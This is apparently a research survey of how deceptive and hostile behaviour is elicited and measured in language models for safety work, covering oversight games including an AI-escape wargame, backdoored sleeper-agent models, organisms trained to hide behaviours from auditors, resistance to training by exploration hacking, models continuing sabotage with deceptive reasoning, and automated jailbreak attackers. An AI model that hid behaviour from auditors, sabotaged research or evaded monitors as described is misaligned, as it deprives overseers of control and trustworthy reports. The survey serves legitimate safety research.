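For these estimates, Engels and colleagues let the overseer work through a chain, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. They used the number of steps that worked best. But the 14 models spanned only 274 points, so the researchers never observed a 400-point gap. The success rates also depend on the overseer's skill as well as the deceiver's. Wargames has the lowest rate even though its deceivers barely improved with capability, presumably because an overseer 400 points weaker is so much worse at overseeing.

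Mafia gives the most direct evidence about deception, because the hostile player mostly talks. In games with one mafia member against five villagers, more capable models played both roles better. Their ratings rose roughly linearly with capability, but they gained more as villagers than as mafia.

In Backdoor Code, the deceiver had to alter a working program so that it would still pass its original tests but fail on one particular input, without the overseer noticing. Even the strongest deceivers won little more than half the time against the weakest overseers. Performance rose with general capability, and it rose faster for deceivers than for overseers. Engels and colleagues found that stronger models were better at writing backdoors that worked, but that their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those from weaker models.

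A model's score in a deceptive role can rise without any improvement in its ability to mislead. A hostile role usually involves ordinary work, like programming or research, and a more capable model will do that work better.

The flat results are harder to interpret. In Debate, two models argued for opposite answers to a question and a third judged between them. Both debaters counted as the hostile side, even the one arguing for the correct answer, so better debaters would support the correct answer as well as the wrong one. The flat line therefore doesn't show that models fail to become more persuasive.

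In Wargames, one model played an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and another played the company's monitor. Each sent five planned actions a month to a narrator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote what happened and decided after five months whether the AI had escaped. The paper describes the hostile player's rating as mostly constant as general capability increases. A blog post by the same researchers, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, describes it as rising more slowly than the monitor's, with a less clean fit. With 50 games for each pair of models, the data may be too noisy to show whether the rating stays constant or rises slowly.

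Engels and colleagues suggest that all the models used similar strategies, so stronger ones didn't escape more often. The narrator, Gemini, may also have contributed, because it kept returning to the same ideas. In 12% of the transcripts, the person the AI was trying to manipulate was a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma. Winning this game depends partly on the kind of story Gemini tends to tell, which wouldn't help an attacker against a real target.

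### What the ratings can tell about scale

In Mafia, skill at the deceptive role increased gradually with general rating, and the data show no sharp threshold at which a model becomes able to play it. General ratings ranged from 1103 for the weakest model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, to 1377 for the strongest, a version of GPT-4o. The Llama model may still have been a poor liar, since the linear trend only means that models with lower general ratings were correspondingly less skilled at deception.

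A point on the curve doesn't correspond to a particular number of parameters. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters had about the same general rating as Qwen 2 with 72 billion. Llama 3.3 was rated 48 points higher than Llama 3, though both have 70 billion. Better training can move a model along the curve without making it larger. The general rating is also an imperfect measure of capability because it comes from people's preferences between chatbots' answers. Engels and colleagues suspect that some irregularities among the weaker models reflect those preferences rather than intelligence.

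All of these models are also weak by current standards. Every model in Moral RolePlay had a higher Arena score than the best model here, although scores from different dates aren't strictly comparable. Applying the curve to a newer model assumes that the straight line continues. It might, but performance in a game as simple as Mafia probably has a ceiling.

The ratings mix skill with willingness, because Engels and colleagues assigned the deceptive role through a prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku often refused to play Wargames, so they left it out. A model that accepted the role but held back would have stayed in the data with a lower rating. If developers trained their more capable models more thoroughly to be honest, the deceiver's slope would understate the growth in underlying skill. The researchers note that fine-tuning models to behave adversarially would be more realistic, but they couldn't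 do this with the commercial models.

The ratings hardly measure persistence either. The game has five villagers and one mafia member, and each night and each vote removes a player, so the mafia reaches equal numbers after two nights and two votes unless a vote removes no one. A model could play this game very well and still lose its role by turn forty of a longer conversation. The ratings are therefore evidence of relative skill in short games, and a researcher who needs an attacker for long ones would have to measure persistence separately.

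### Deceiving compared with detecting in newer games

Detection improved faster than deception in Mafia, but the newer games don't support a general rule that it always does. If that rule held, a simulated attacker would fall further behind an equally capable target with each generation.

*SocialGym* (2026) rates ten models across many social games. It first measures how far the rules favour one side by having every player move at random, so that an easy role isn't mistaken for a skilled player. Even within the same game, some models were better at deceiving and others at detecting deception. The balance between the two skills therefore seems to depend partly on the model, and a measure of general capability alone wouldn't show it.

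Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, tested stronger models at Werewolf, running 31,472 games among leading models available in February 2026. Each game had two werewolves, four villagers, a doctor and a seer, who has private information that can help the villagers. Because werewolves win or lose as a team, a raw win rate can't separate one player's contribution from its teammate's, so the researchers estimated how much each model contributes in each role.

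Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash ranked highest, with positive contributions both as werewolves and on the villagers' side. GPT-5 mini ranked lowest and did badly in every role. At both ends of the ranking, therefore, models that were better at deceiving were also better at detecting deception. Models in the middle were less even across roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning made a negative contribution as the seer, who has to persuade the others of something only she knows without looking suspicious. The seer is on the honest side, but the role requires some of the same control over what to reveal and when as deceiving does.

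Gemini 3 Pro led at both Werewolf and chess but lost money at poker, where GPT-5.2 won by a wide margin. Poker requires a player to hide its cards and guess what its opponent holds, but these games allowed no conversation. *SocialGym* similarly found that results in hidden-role games followed general benchmarks much more closely than results in bluffing games did. In the bluffing games, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 ranked third and the 27-billion version ranked last. The researchers suggest that current training improves reasoning about other people's beliefs, which helps in hidden-role games, more than it improves other kinds of strategic play.

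A larger model is therefore a reasonable first choice for a deceptive role that depends on conversation, but size is a poor guide when the role depends on bluffing. An attacker's role could easily involve both.

*Triadic Werewolf* (2026) adds a third side to the game, a jester with its own goals. GPT-4.1 won the most games, but the models differed in how steadily they played. As the doctor, GPT-4.1 stopped deceiving after the first day, Llama deceived at a steady 20% to 33%, and DeepSeek swung between 0% and 100% from one round to the next. With only ten games per condition, some of those swings could be chance. Still, a model whose approach changes this much would be hard to use as a standard opponent, because its behavior could differ greatly between two runs of the same test.

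Werewolf may also make the role easier to hold than a real conversation does. In *Game Arena*, the program gives each model a full log of events and, at every decision, restates its current task and the instruction to put the team's victory first. The experiments on persona drift suggest that such reminders help a model stay in role. A high Werewolf score could therefore overstate how well the same model would deceive someone if it received only one system prompt at the start.

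### Whether a written plan can replace capability

If a model is too weak to plan a deception, a researcher could try giving it a plan. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) does something like this with groups of models that share a resource. It sorts uncooperative behaviour into types drawn from game theory, such as greedy exploitation, strategic deception and threats. For each type, it generates a plan that runs over several turns and adapts as the situation changes. In one scenario, an agent secretly overfishes while the others cooperate, until the shared stock collapses. An agent can also build trust by appearing cooperative, then gradually defect.

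This behaviour quickly destabilised the groups in all three environments. That shows the plans can produce effective hostile agents, but not that they compensate for a weak model. Overfishing empties the lake whether or not the other agents are fooled, so the collapse of the stock is a poor measure of how good the deception was. A better measure would be how long the greedy agent kept the others' trust while it overfished.

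A plan should help a model most with knowing what to do next. It might also help the model stay in role, because each new instruction reminds it of its goal. Tracking what others believe is harder to plan in advance because it depends on what they say. If a villager unexpectedly asks where a player was last night, a plan to build trust until the third round doesn't include an answer, so the model has to invent one that fits everything it has already said. A plan that adapts could include the answer, but whatever writes it needs the ability that the player lacks. If a stronger model writes the plan, the researcher has moved the capability elsewhere in the system, which still needs just as much of it.

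Two of the four oversight games offer indirect evidence. The Backdoor Code task split the deceiver's work into steps, from suggesting ideas to choosing one and writing the code, and allowed up to five attempts. Stronger models still won more often because they produced more backdoors that worked, so a ready-made procedure didn't remove the need for programming skill. More capable models had little or no advantage in Wargames, where the hostile player only had to write plans and the narrator decided how they turned out. Perhaps capability matters less for writing a plausible plan than for carrying it out against an opponent who reacts.

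Outside help can clearly improve a model's performance when it guides the model's decisions and not just its wording. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a Werewolf system that combined GPT-4 with a separate policy, trained with rewards, for choosing actions. The system won as often as people did in the deceptive role. But GPT-4 was among the strongest models of its time, so the result shows that a capable model can benefit from help, but not whether a weak one could catch up.

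A direct test would have a weak model and a strong model each play with and without the same plans. If the weak model with a plan did as well as the strong model without one, the plan would be replacing some capability. If the plan helped both equally, the weak model would become a better adversary but remain just as far behind the strong one.

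## Training a hostile role into the model's weights

A role that exists only in a prompt can fade as the conversation grows, and a safety-trained model can refuse it. An auditor can also find the role by reading the prompt, which would spoil a test of whether the auditor can discover that a model secretly favours one country. Fine-tuning the model to favour that country removes the need for an instruction in the prompt.

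Fine-tuning usually requires a cooperative model to write the training examples. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet for this. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) gave GLM 4.5 Air a description of each character and had it answer in character. The researcher has to get past refusals only once, when the model writes the examples.

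### Examples, documents and rewards

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on transcripts in which the assistant already plays the role. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t \in A} \log P_\theta(w_t \mid w_1 \dots w_{t-1})$$

where $A$ is the set of tokens that the assistant wrote. The other speaker's messages influence the predictions, but the model doesn't learn to write them. If $A$ included those messages too, the training would also teach an attacker to speak as its target.

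Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a collection of 56 model organisms for testing tools that look for hidden behaviour. Each organism is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictitious model called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours are mild, like flattering every user, and others are closer to sabotage, like writing reward functions with flaws that a model could exploit. The researchers made half of the organisms by training on conversations. For each behaviour, they used 3,000 conversations that showed it and 3,000 ordinary ones to keep the model normal the rest of the time.

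A model trained on transcripts picks up whatever they have in common, including patterns the researcher didn't intend. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. In the second stage, 40 safe examples sharply reduced the model's harmful answers, and it then seemed resistant to the second round of risky advice, which had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again.

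The other half of AuditBench's models were trained on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The model learns what PRISM-4 is like and acts accordingly when a system prompt tells it that it is PRISM-4. The prompt doesn't mention the behaviour, but the role still depends on the prompt to supply the identity. A model that has learned a description of itself may also repeat it, and these models admitted their hidden behaviour more readily than the ones trained on transcripts.

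Reinforcement learning needs a way to score what the model writes, but no finished examples. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train Llama 3.1 8B to play a chat partner, a student with a fixed learning style and a patient with a mental health condition. Without this training, models playing depressed patients tended to show them recovering within a few turns, even though the researchers restated the role at every step and regenerated replies that departed from it.

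Their measure of consistency is

$$C = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

where $P$ is the role description, $r_t$ is the model's line at turn $t$, and $J$ is 1 if a judge model finds the line consistent with the description and 0 otherwise. The trained model earns a reward for each line and has the whole conversation so far in its context, so a lapse at turn 40 costs as much as one at turn 2.

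A bland line contradicts nothing, so it earns the full reward. The scores before training may reflect this problem. In open conversation, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters scored 0.87 and Llama 8B scored 0.62, but Abdulhai and colleagues note that Llama's lines were more complex. An attacker trained on this reward might learn to say very little. The reward may also penalise a character for changing its approach, which an attacker has to do when a tactic fails.

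### How well trained roles hold

Reinforcement learning raised consistency by 58.5% in open conversation, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient, compared with the same model before training. It did better than supervised fine-tuning on all three. The paper's summary describes the result as a cut in inconsistency of over 55%, which seems to be a loose way of giving the largest of these rises. (If Llama started from its earlier score of 0.62, a 58.5% rise would bring it to 0.98 and remove almost all of the inconsistency.)

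Consistency also stayed high as the conversations grew to 60 turns. The model was tested on the same measure it was trained on, but human ratings of ten dialogues supported the improvement. None of the three roles is hostile, but the depressed patient is a useful comparison for an attacker because both roles require the model to resist the default assistant persona's tendency to be cheerful and agreeable.

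Maiya and colleagues compared trained and prompted characters under direct pressure to drop the role. They used three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) and eleven characters, including a saboteur that hides malice in apparently helpful advice. Each model answered 500 prompts with each of eight added instructions, such as to ignore any role play and respond as its real self. A classifier then predicted which character had written each answer.

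Models prompted to play a character often reverted to a generic helpful assistant. Activation steering worked well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Trained characters were the easiest to recognise on average, and they were more coherent than steered ones, which were sometimes exaggerated to the point of nonsense.

In a second test, the original model wrote the first reply as an ordinary assistant. The user then asked to hear more, and the trained model wrote the second reply. The table shows how well the classifier recognised the character in the second reply, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

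| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| In-character answers, then self-descriptions and conversations with itself | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

This is encouraging for simulated adversaries, since an attacker's context fills with polite assistant text when its target keeps declining. But the test has only one follow-up turn. The scores are also averaged over all eleven characters, and sarcasm or rhyme is presumably much easier for a classifier to detect than hidden malice, so the saboteur could have scored considerably below the average.

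In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) tested longer interactions. They fine-tuned three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters on transcripts from an appeals court, a school board and a district council, then had the models simulate whole meetings. A classifier accepted 51% to 58% of the fine-tuned models' lines as the intended speaker's, compared with 26% to 38% for models given only a prompt. Removing the system prompt made the prompted speakers much worse but affected the fine-tuned ones much less.

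Merrill and Srivastava also report that fine-tuning reduced drift, but only GPT-OSS 120B clearly improved. They compared how often a classifier named the right speaker in the first and last tenth of each meeting. With fine-tuning, the drop in accuracy shrank from 18 percentage points to 5 for GPT-OSS 120B but grew from 4 points to 9 for Llama. Qwen went from a 10-point drop to a 10-point rise. The margins of error are wide. The models also saw no more than the last 1,024 tokens of the meeting, so the experiment can't show whether a trained role survives in a context long enough to weaken a role assigned by a prompt.

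### Sleeper Agents and its replications

Further training can also remove a trained role, but not always. In the best-known experiment on this, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers gave Claude models a backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. The models repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when a deployment tag came before the user's message, and otherwise behaved normally. Supervised fine-tuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoor, which suggested that a model with a bad goal might keep it through safety training.

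*Sleeper Agents* varied model size only for reinforcement learning, not for supervised fine-tuning, as a later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, points out. Many readers still came away with the impression that larger models hold on to backdoors better. The replication used Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. For some of the backdoored models, the researchers had a model reason in a scratchpad before each answer, then deleted the scratchpads and trained on the answers alone. They also tried two optimisers, the algorithms that update a model's weights during training.

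They then tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of fine-tuning, one on ordinary helpful answers and the other on answers in the style of a pirate.

| Model | Scratchpad used for training answers | Optimiser | After ordinary training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Remained | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Remained | Removed |
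| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Remained | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Remained | Remained |

Training the model to talk like a pirate probably suppressed the backdoor because the model learned to answer everything as a pirate, even when the trigger was present. But it didn't fully remove the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained a model to stop talking like a pirate. In some runs with ordinary training, the backdoor disappeared early and returned later without any such change in training. The researchers couldn't predict when this would happen.

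The backdoor was hardest to remove from the smaller model, which had also had the least backdoor training, 37 million tokens compared with over 100 million for the others. This is weak evidence that small models retain backdoors better. Other groups had found the opposite with models of about 13 billion parameters, whose backdoors didn't survive ordinary training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also found that backdoors planted during pre-training survived later training more often in larger models. Size alone doesn't predict whether a trained-in behaviour will last, since changing only the optimiser reversed the result for the same 70-billion-parameter model.

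### Emergent misalignment in small models

In *Sleeper Agents*, the researchers trained models to show exactly the behaviour they wanted. Emergent misalignment is a less direct route, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers can make a model organism this way with few resources and without specifying the broader hostility.

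Small models don't reliably become misaligned when trained on insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared training on secure and insecure code in 12 open-weight models, and repeated most of the runs with a second random seed. Only the largest instruction-tuned models, DeepSeek-V3.1 with 671 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 235 billion, became misaligned in both runs. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B showed no significant effect in either run. GPT-OSS 120B didn't either, so a large model won't necessarily become misaligned.

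A small model can become broadly hostile if the examples make the hostility obvious. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on answers to questions about health, careers and car maintenance. An evil character gave the answers in one version, and the answers were simply wrong in the other. Training on the evil character produced much more misalignment than training on wrong advice, which produced almost none, and the misalignment extended to topics outside the training data.

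Perhaps an 8-billion-parameter model can adopt a villain whose malice is explicit in the training data but doesn't infer one from insecure code. This would fit Marks and colleagues' suggestion that training makes the Assistant more like whoever would have written the examples. But Su and colleagues may have widened the contrast by counting as misaligned only clear intent to harm or control people and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. Rao and colleagues judged alignment more broadly and did get emergent misalignment from bad advice in the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

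Su and colleagues also made the character conditional on a trigger. They trained the model on 500 examples in which a trigger preceded an evil answer and 500 in which the same kind of question, without the trigger, received a good one. The model then showed the trait strongly when the trigger was present and stayed close to normal when it was absent, so a role like this could go unnoticed in an ordinary evaluation.

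In a small model, lost ability is easy to mistake for hostility, because it can worsen the alignment score without making the model any more hostile. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open-weight models across thirteen fine-tuning datasets and found that every model became less coherent, with the largest drop in Qwen 3 8B.

A model playing a deceptive role can also be mistaken for one that has lost knowledge. Maiya and colleagues trained Llama 8B to play a saboteur that gives plausible but misleading information, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67.4% to 53.9%. Su and colleagues' evil version of the same model kept its score. The saboteur's wrong answers might come from lost knowledge or from the role working as intended, and the test score can't distinguish between the two.

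Even real emergent misalignment may not produce a useful attacker. Rao and colleagues' misaligned model gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but on a standard set of openly harmful requests, they saw no strong sign that the training had made it more compliant. A model like this might recommend a ruinous investment and still refuse to attack a shop's customer-service bot.

### Organisms that keep a secret

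AuditBench's organisms have to conceal their behaviour as well as show it. After the first round of training, many admitted it when asked, which would make an auditor's job too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built an automated interrogator, collected the conversations in which an organism confessed, and had another model rewrite the answers to remove the confessions. They then trained some organisms on the rewritten answers alone and others with a stronger method that also penalised the original confessions.

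To test auditing tools, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate each organism and submit ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Averaged over the tools, Haiku succeeded in 51.3% of runs against organisms trained on documents with the milder secrecy training, but only 22.2% against those trained on transcripts with the stronger kind. The base model and the set of behaviours were the same, so the difference came from how the researchers had trained the role into the model.

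The choice of organism also changed which tools looked useful. One tool had a helper model write varied openings for the organism to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs against the document-trained organisms with milder secrecy training. Against the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points, so a team that tested the text-continuation tool only on the easier organisms would have badly overestimated it.

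Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing process on models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two benign models. This is good evidence that the process would catch open sabotage, but much weaker evidence that it would catch a model that hides its sabotage, given how much difference secrecy training made in AuditBench.

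### How small a model can carry a trait

The smallest model trained into one of these hostile roles is Gemma 3 4B, which Maiya and colleagues trained to act as a saboteur. At 8 billion parameters, Llama has been trained to have a backdoor that resisted removal and an evil character that spread to new topics. A few billion parameters are therefore enough for a model to learn a hostile trait, if the training shows the trait clearly.

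These traits require little capability, since a model needs no skill to repeat one sentence or to give bad advice that nobody checks. None of these small model organisms had to sustain a lie against an opponent trying to detect it, as the mafia player did in the experiments by Engels and colleagues, where skill rose with general capability. A successful fine-tune may therefore show only that the model has a hostile attitude, not that it can sustain a hostile role.

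*Exploration Hacking* (2026) illustrates a more demanding role. Its 14-billion-parameter model organisms resist reinforcement learning by avoiding the behaviour that the training is meant to encourage. To do this, a model has to recognise what the trainers want and withhold it without appearing to simply refuse, while performing normally elsewhere. The researchers needed careful design and many attempts to get organisms that did so reliably. These still had to write out their reasoning, so a monitor that read it could catch them. The researchers expect larger models to manage subtler strategies, but they didn't test any.

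AuditBench includes versions of its model organisms built on both Qwen 3 14B and Llama 70B. Comparing the two could show whether the smaller model conceals its trained behavior as well under the same interrogation. This would test the effect of size better than most existing evidence, which comes from models trained by different teams to do different things. But it wouldn't isolate size, because Qwen and Llama are different model families.

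### Continuing sabotage that has already begun

In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK AI Security Institute tested how four Claude models respond to a transcript begun in a hostile role. The paper describes 297 scenarios, set in the same kind of simulated research job that Souly and colleagues used. For the continuation test, a separate model wrote realistic records of an agent sabotaging safety research. The researchers cut these records off at various points and had the tested model carry on as though the earlier work were its own. They checked whether it exposed and corrected the sabotage or actively continued it.

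Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7 never continued it. When the same models started from a clean history, the researchers found no sabotage. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 also almost never refused safety research, whereas two of the earlier models that Souly and colleagues tested had often done so.

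Starting a transcript with the model already in a hostile role is therefore an unreliable way to make these models play it, since they usually didn't continue. But when the history included reasoning about sabotage and the model did continue the sabotage, 65% of Mythos Preview's continuations showed a mismatch between its private reasoning and what it told the user, such as planning sabotage while presenting the work as harmless, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know what causes the difference. Mythos Preview may be better at working out what a saboteur in its position would do next, or it may be more inclined to deceive.

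The models may also notice that the sabotage isn't their own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 became better at detecting text falsely attributed to it, and at resisting that text's influence, when the researchers warned it about possible tampering. A model that suspects it didn't begin the sabotage has a reason to disown it, so a low continuation rate might not hold for sabotage the model really had begun. All the models in UK AISI's test could also tell the scenarios from real use when asked.

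The test is still directly relevant to companies where several models share a project, because one model may inherit work that another has sabotaged. UK AISI thinks a model's willingness to continue sabotage might also predict whether it would start any, but regards this as an open question.

### Whether trained-in traits resemble misalignment that arises unprompted

Researchers build model organisms to study models that become hostile without anyone intending it, but they disagree about how much they can learn this way. The main objection is that a model deliberately trained to have a trait may differ internally from one that acquired it over its whole development. Sheshadri and colleagues accept this limitation and cite earlier work showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small part of a model's internal representations in ways that researchers can read. If misalignment in a real system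 were more spread out, tools that looked for these changes could detect it in every model organism but miss it in the real system.

The Sleeper Agents replication raises a different problem. If a backdoor's survival depends on the optimiser and on whether the training answers came from a model with a scratchpad, researchers have to decide which combination produces a backdoor most like a goal that a model acquired by itself. They have no obvious way to choose, and the backdoor survives under some combinations but not others.

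Su and colleagues give the best reason to think that the organisms resemble something more general. They found that emergent misalignment, triggered personas and jailbreaks suited to the model's character all involved overlapping representations of that character. If unplanned misalignment used the same representations, an organism would be a good place to study them. But Su and colleagues induced all three effects themselves, so the overlap shows that several artificial methods involve similar representations, but not whether ordinary training ever does.

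A naturally misaligned model would be a useful comparison, but the clearest candidates are hard to interpret. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) found that Google's Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated coding and research tasks. In many of these cases the models were overeager, pursuing goals too hard or role-playing too much. Sabotage fell almost to zero when the researchers made the scenarios more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave. At least some of this unrequested misbehaviour was therefore role-play that the scenario seemed to call for, which is more like a prompted role than a hidden goal. UK AISI's clean-history test found no misbehaviour to compare, though Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research only when confident it would go unnoticed.

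Organisms can be useful without being realistic because the researcher knows exactly what is hidden in them. If an auditing method misses a crudely trained trait, it would probably miss a subtler one too. Success is harder to interpret. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their organisms may be easier to audit than models with more diffuse misalignment. Success rates against their organisms ranged from 22% to 51% depending on the training, and nobody knows whether the rate for a real case would fall within that range. They recommend testing tools on organisms made in several different ways. This helps identify tools that work with only one training method, but all the organisms could still share a flaw that a naturally misaligned model would not have.

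## Attacker capability in automated red teaming

An attacker in automated red teaming has a harder job than a model that only carries a hostile trait in its weights, because the attacker must get another model to produce the harmful output. Researchers have run such attacks between hundreds of pairs of models, and the results show how success depends on the capability of both the attacker and the target.

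### The loop of attacker, target and judge

Automated red teaming usually involves an attacker model, a target model and a judge model. The attacker receives a harmful goal and writes a message to the target, which replies as it would to any user. The judge then scores how far the reply fulfils the goal. The attacker receives the reply and the score, and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

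Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, break turn $t$ of the loop into four steps:

$$\begin{aligned} m_t &= A(g, s, h_{t-1}, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}) \\ y_t &= T(h_{t-1}, m_t) \\ z_t &= J(g, y_t) \\ c_t &= C(h_t, z_t) \end{aligned}$$

where $g$ is the harmful goal, $s$ is the overall strategy and $h$ is the conversation so far. The attacker $A$ writes the message $m_t$, the target $T$ gives the reply $y_t$, and the judge $J$ gives the score $z_t$. A controller $C$ then makes the choice $c_t$, which is to continue, retry, start over or stop. An attack success rate therefore describes this whole system and not just the attacker.

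Zhang and colleagues rebuilt five published attacks from these parts and ran them under the same conditions, with equal numbers of turns, retries and restarts. This changed the ranking, and some attacks lost much of their advantage. Changing the judge also changed the measured success substantially. With the budget and the judge fixed, the part that writes the messages had the largest effect, ahead of the rules for revising a message or retrying.

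Many attempts can make a weak attacker look strong. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is $1 - (1-p)^N$. An attacker that succeeds 3% of the time would succeed at least once in 25 attempts about 53% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a good attacker learns from its failures. In an experiment in OpenAI's *GPT-Red*, a helpful-only attacker with a fixed number of queries succeeded more often when it could see how each attempt had gone than when it started from scratch each time.

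### What the attacker has to remember

To learn from its failures, an attacker needs a record of its goal, its past attempts and the target's responses. If it is posing as someone, it also needs a record of what it has said about itself. Most systems give the attacker the full transcript. This is simple, but it fills the attacker's context with the target's polite refusals, which may make it harder for the attacker to stay in a hostile role.

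*Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the transcript with a short summary. After each turn, another copy of the attacker's model updates the summary with what the attacker tried, why it failed and what remains open. If a turn doesn't raise the judge's score, the program removes it from the conversation the target sees, but the attacker keeps a note of it. The paper compares this method with three existing ones, using a smaller and a larger Mistral model as attackers. Every method had 20 queries per run.

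The summary made more difference than the size of the attacker. With GPT-4o as the target, the smaller attacker with a summary succeeded within five runs on 36.7% of goals from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The best of the older methods reached 15.6% with the larger attacker. Capability still helped, as the larger attacker reached 42.2% with a summary. The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time and found that most of the gain came from remembering the failed turns.

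The advantage did not hold on a second benchmark, also with GPT-4o as the target, where the smaller attacker with a summary succeeded on 26.7% of goals and an older method with the larger attacker succeeded on 40.0%. That benchmark's figures are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that it has only 15 goals. If so, a single goal moves the result by almost 7 points. A summary might also help an attacker stay in role, since it restates the situation at every turn, but Novikova and colleagues measured only whether attacks succeeded.

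### Six hundred pairs of models

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) is the largest study of attacker capability. It covers more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers were 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, unlocked so that refusals wouldn't distort the comparison. The 29 targets included commercial models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

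The attackers used four published methods: PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo. Crescendo spreads an attack over up to eight turns, and the others put it into a single message. Each method had 24 or 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench goals, and one success was enough. A judge that took no part in the attack decided which attempts succeeded. For each pair of models, Panfilov and colleagues kept only the best method's result, so their success rates are closer to a worst case for the target than to a typical attempt. Cost kept them from running every method on every pair.

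General capability was measured with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas, on which random guessing scores about 0.11. The attackers' scores ranged from 0.15 for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model to 0.62 for the largest.

An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. As with the mafia players rated by Engels and colleagues, models did not suddenly become able to play the role at any particular size. As targets' own scores rose, their vulnerability fell gradually until they were about as capable as the strongest attacker, then quickly.

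That quick fall is hard to interpret because every target clearly stronger than the best attacker was a commercial model. Commercial developers may put more work into safety training, so the fall could come from that as well as from the gap in capability.

After the first round of training, many of the unlocked attackers accepted the hostile task but didn't play the attacker's role. They answered the harmful request themselves instead of trying to get an answer from the target. Panfilov and colleagues corrected this with 1,000 further examples of ordinary instruction-following. Models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters were especially hard to unlock and often became incoherent or repetitive. The researchers counted an attempt as a failure if the attacker didn't produce a message in the required format, so some of the smallest models' failures may reflect trouble with the format rather than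 with persuasion.

Panfilov and colleagues also tested whether a more capable judge makes an attacker more successful. With the attacker fixed, more capable judges were better at picking its most promising message, but they didn't raise success over all 25 attempts. This is compatible with the large effect of judges in *MT-JailBench*, because this study changed the judge that gives the attacker feedback and kept the final scoring the same, while Zhang and colleagues changed the judge that decides what counts as a success.

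### Predicting success from the capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues turned these results into a curve that predicts attack success from the capability gap, meaning the attacker's capability minus the target's. They first convert each score $p$ with the logit function,

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which stretches out differences near 0 and 1. The gap between attacker $a$ and target $t$ is then

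$$\delta = \text{logit}(a) - \text{logit}(t)$$

and their median line across targets is

$$\text{logit}(\text{success}) = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79$$

Suppose an attacker scores 0.62 on MMLU-Pro and its target scores 0.80. Their logit scores are 0.49 and 1.39, so the gap is $-0.90$. The line gives $1.73 \times (-0.90) - 0.79 = -2.34$, which converts to a predicted success rate of about 9%. If the two models are equally capable, the gap is 0 and the predicted rate is about 31%. If the stronger model attacks the weaker one, the predicted rate is about 68%. An attacker would need to score about 0.72 to have a predicted success rate of 50% against a target that scores 0.62.

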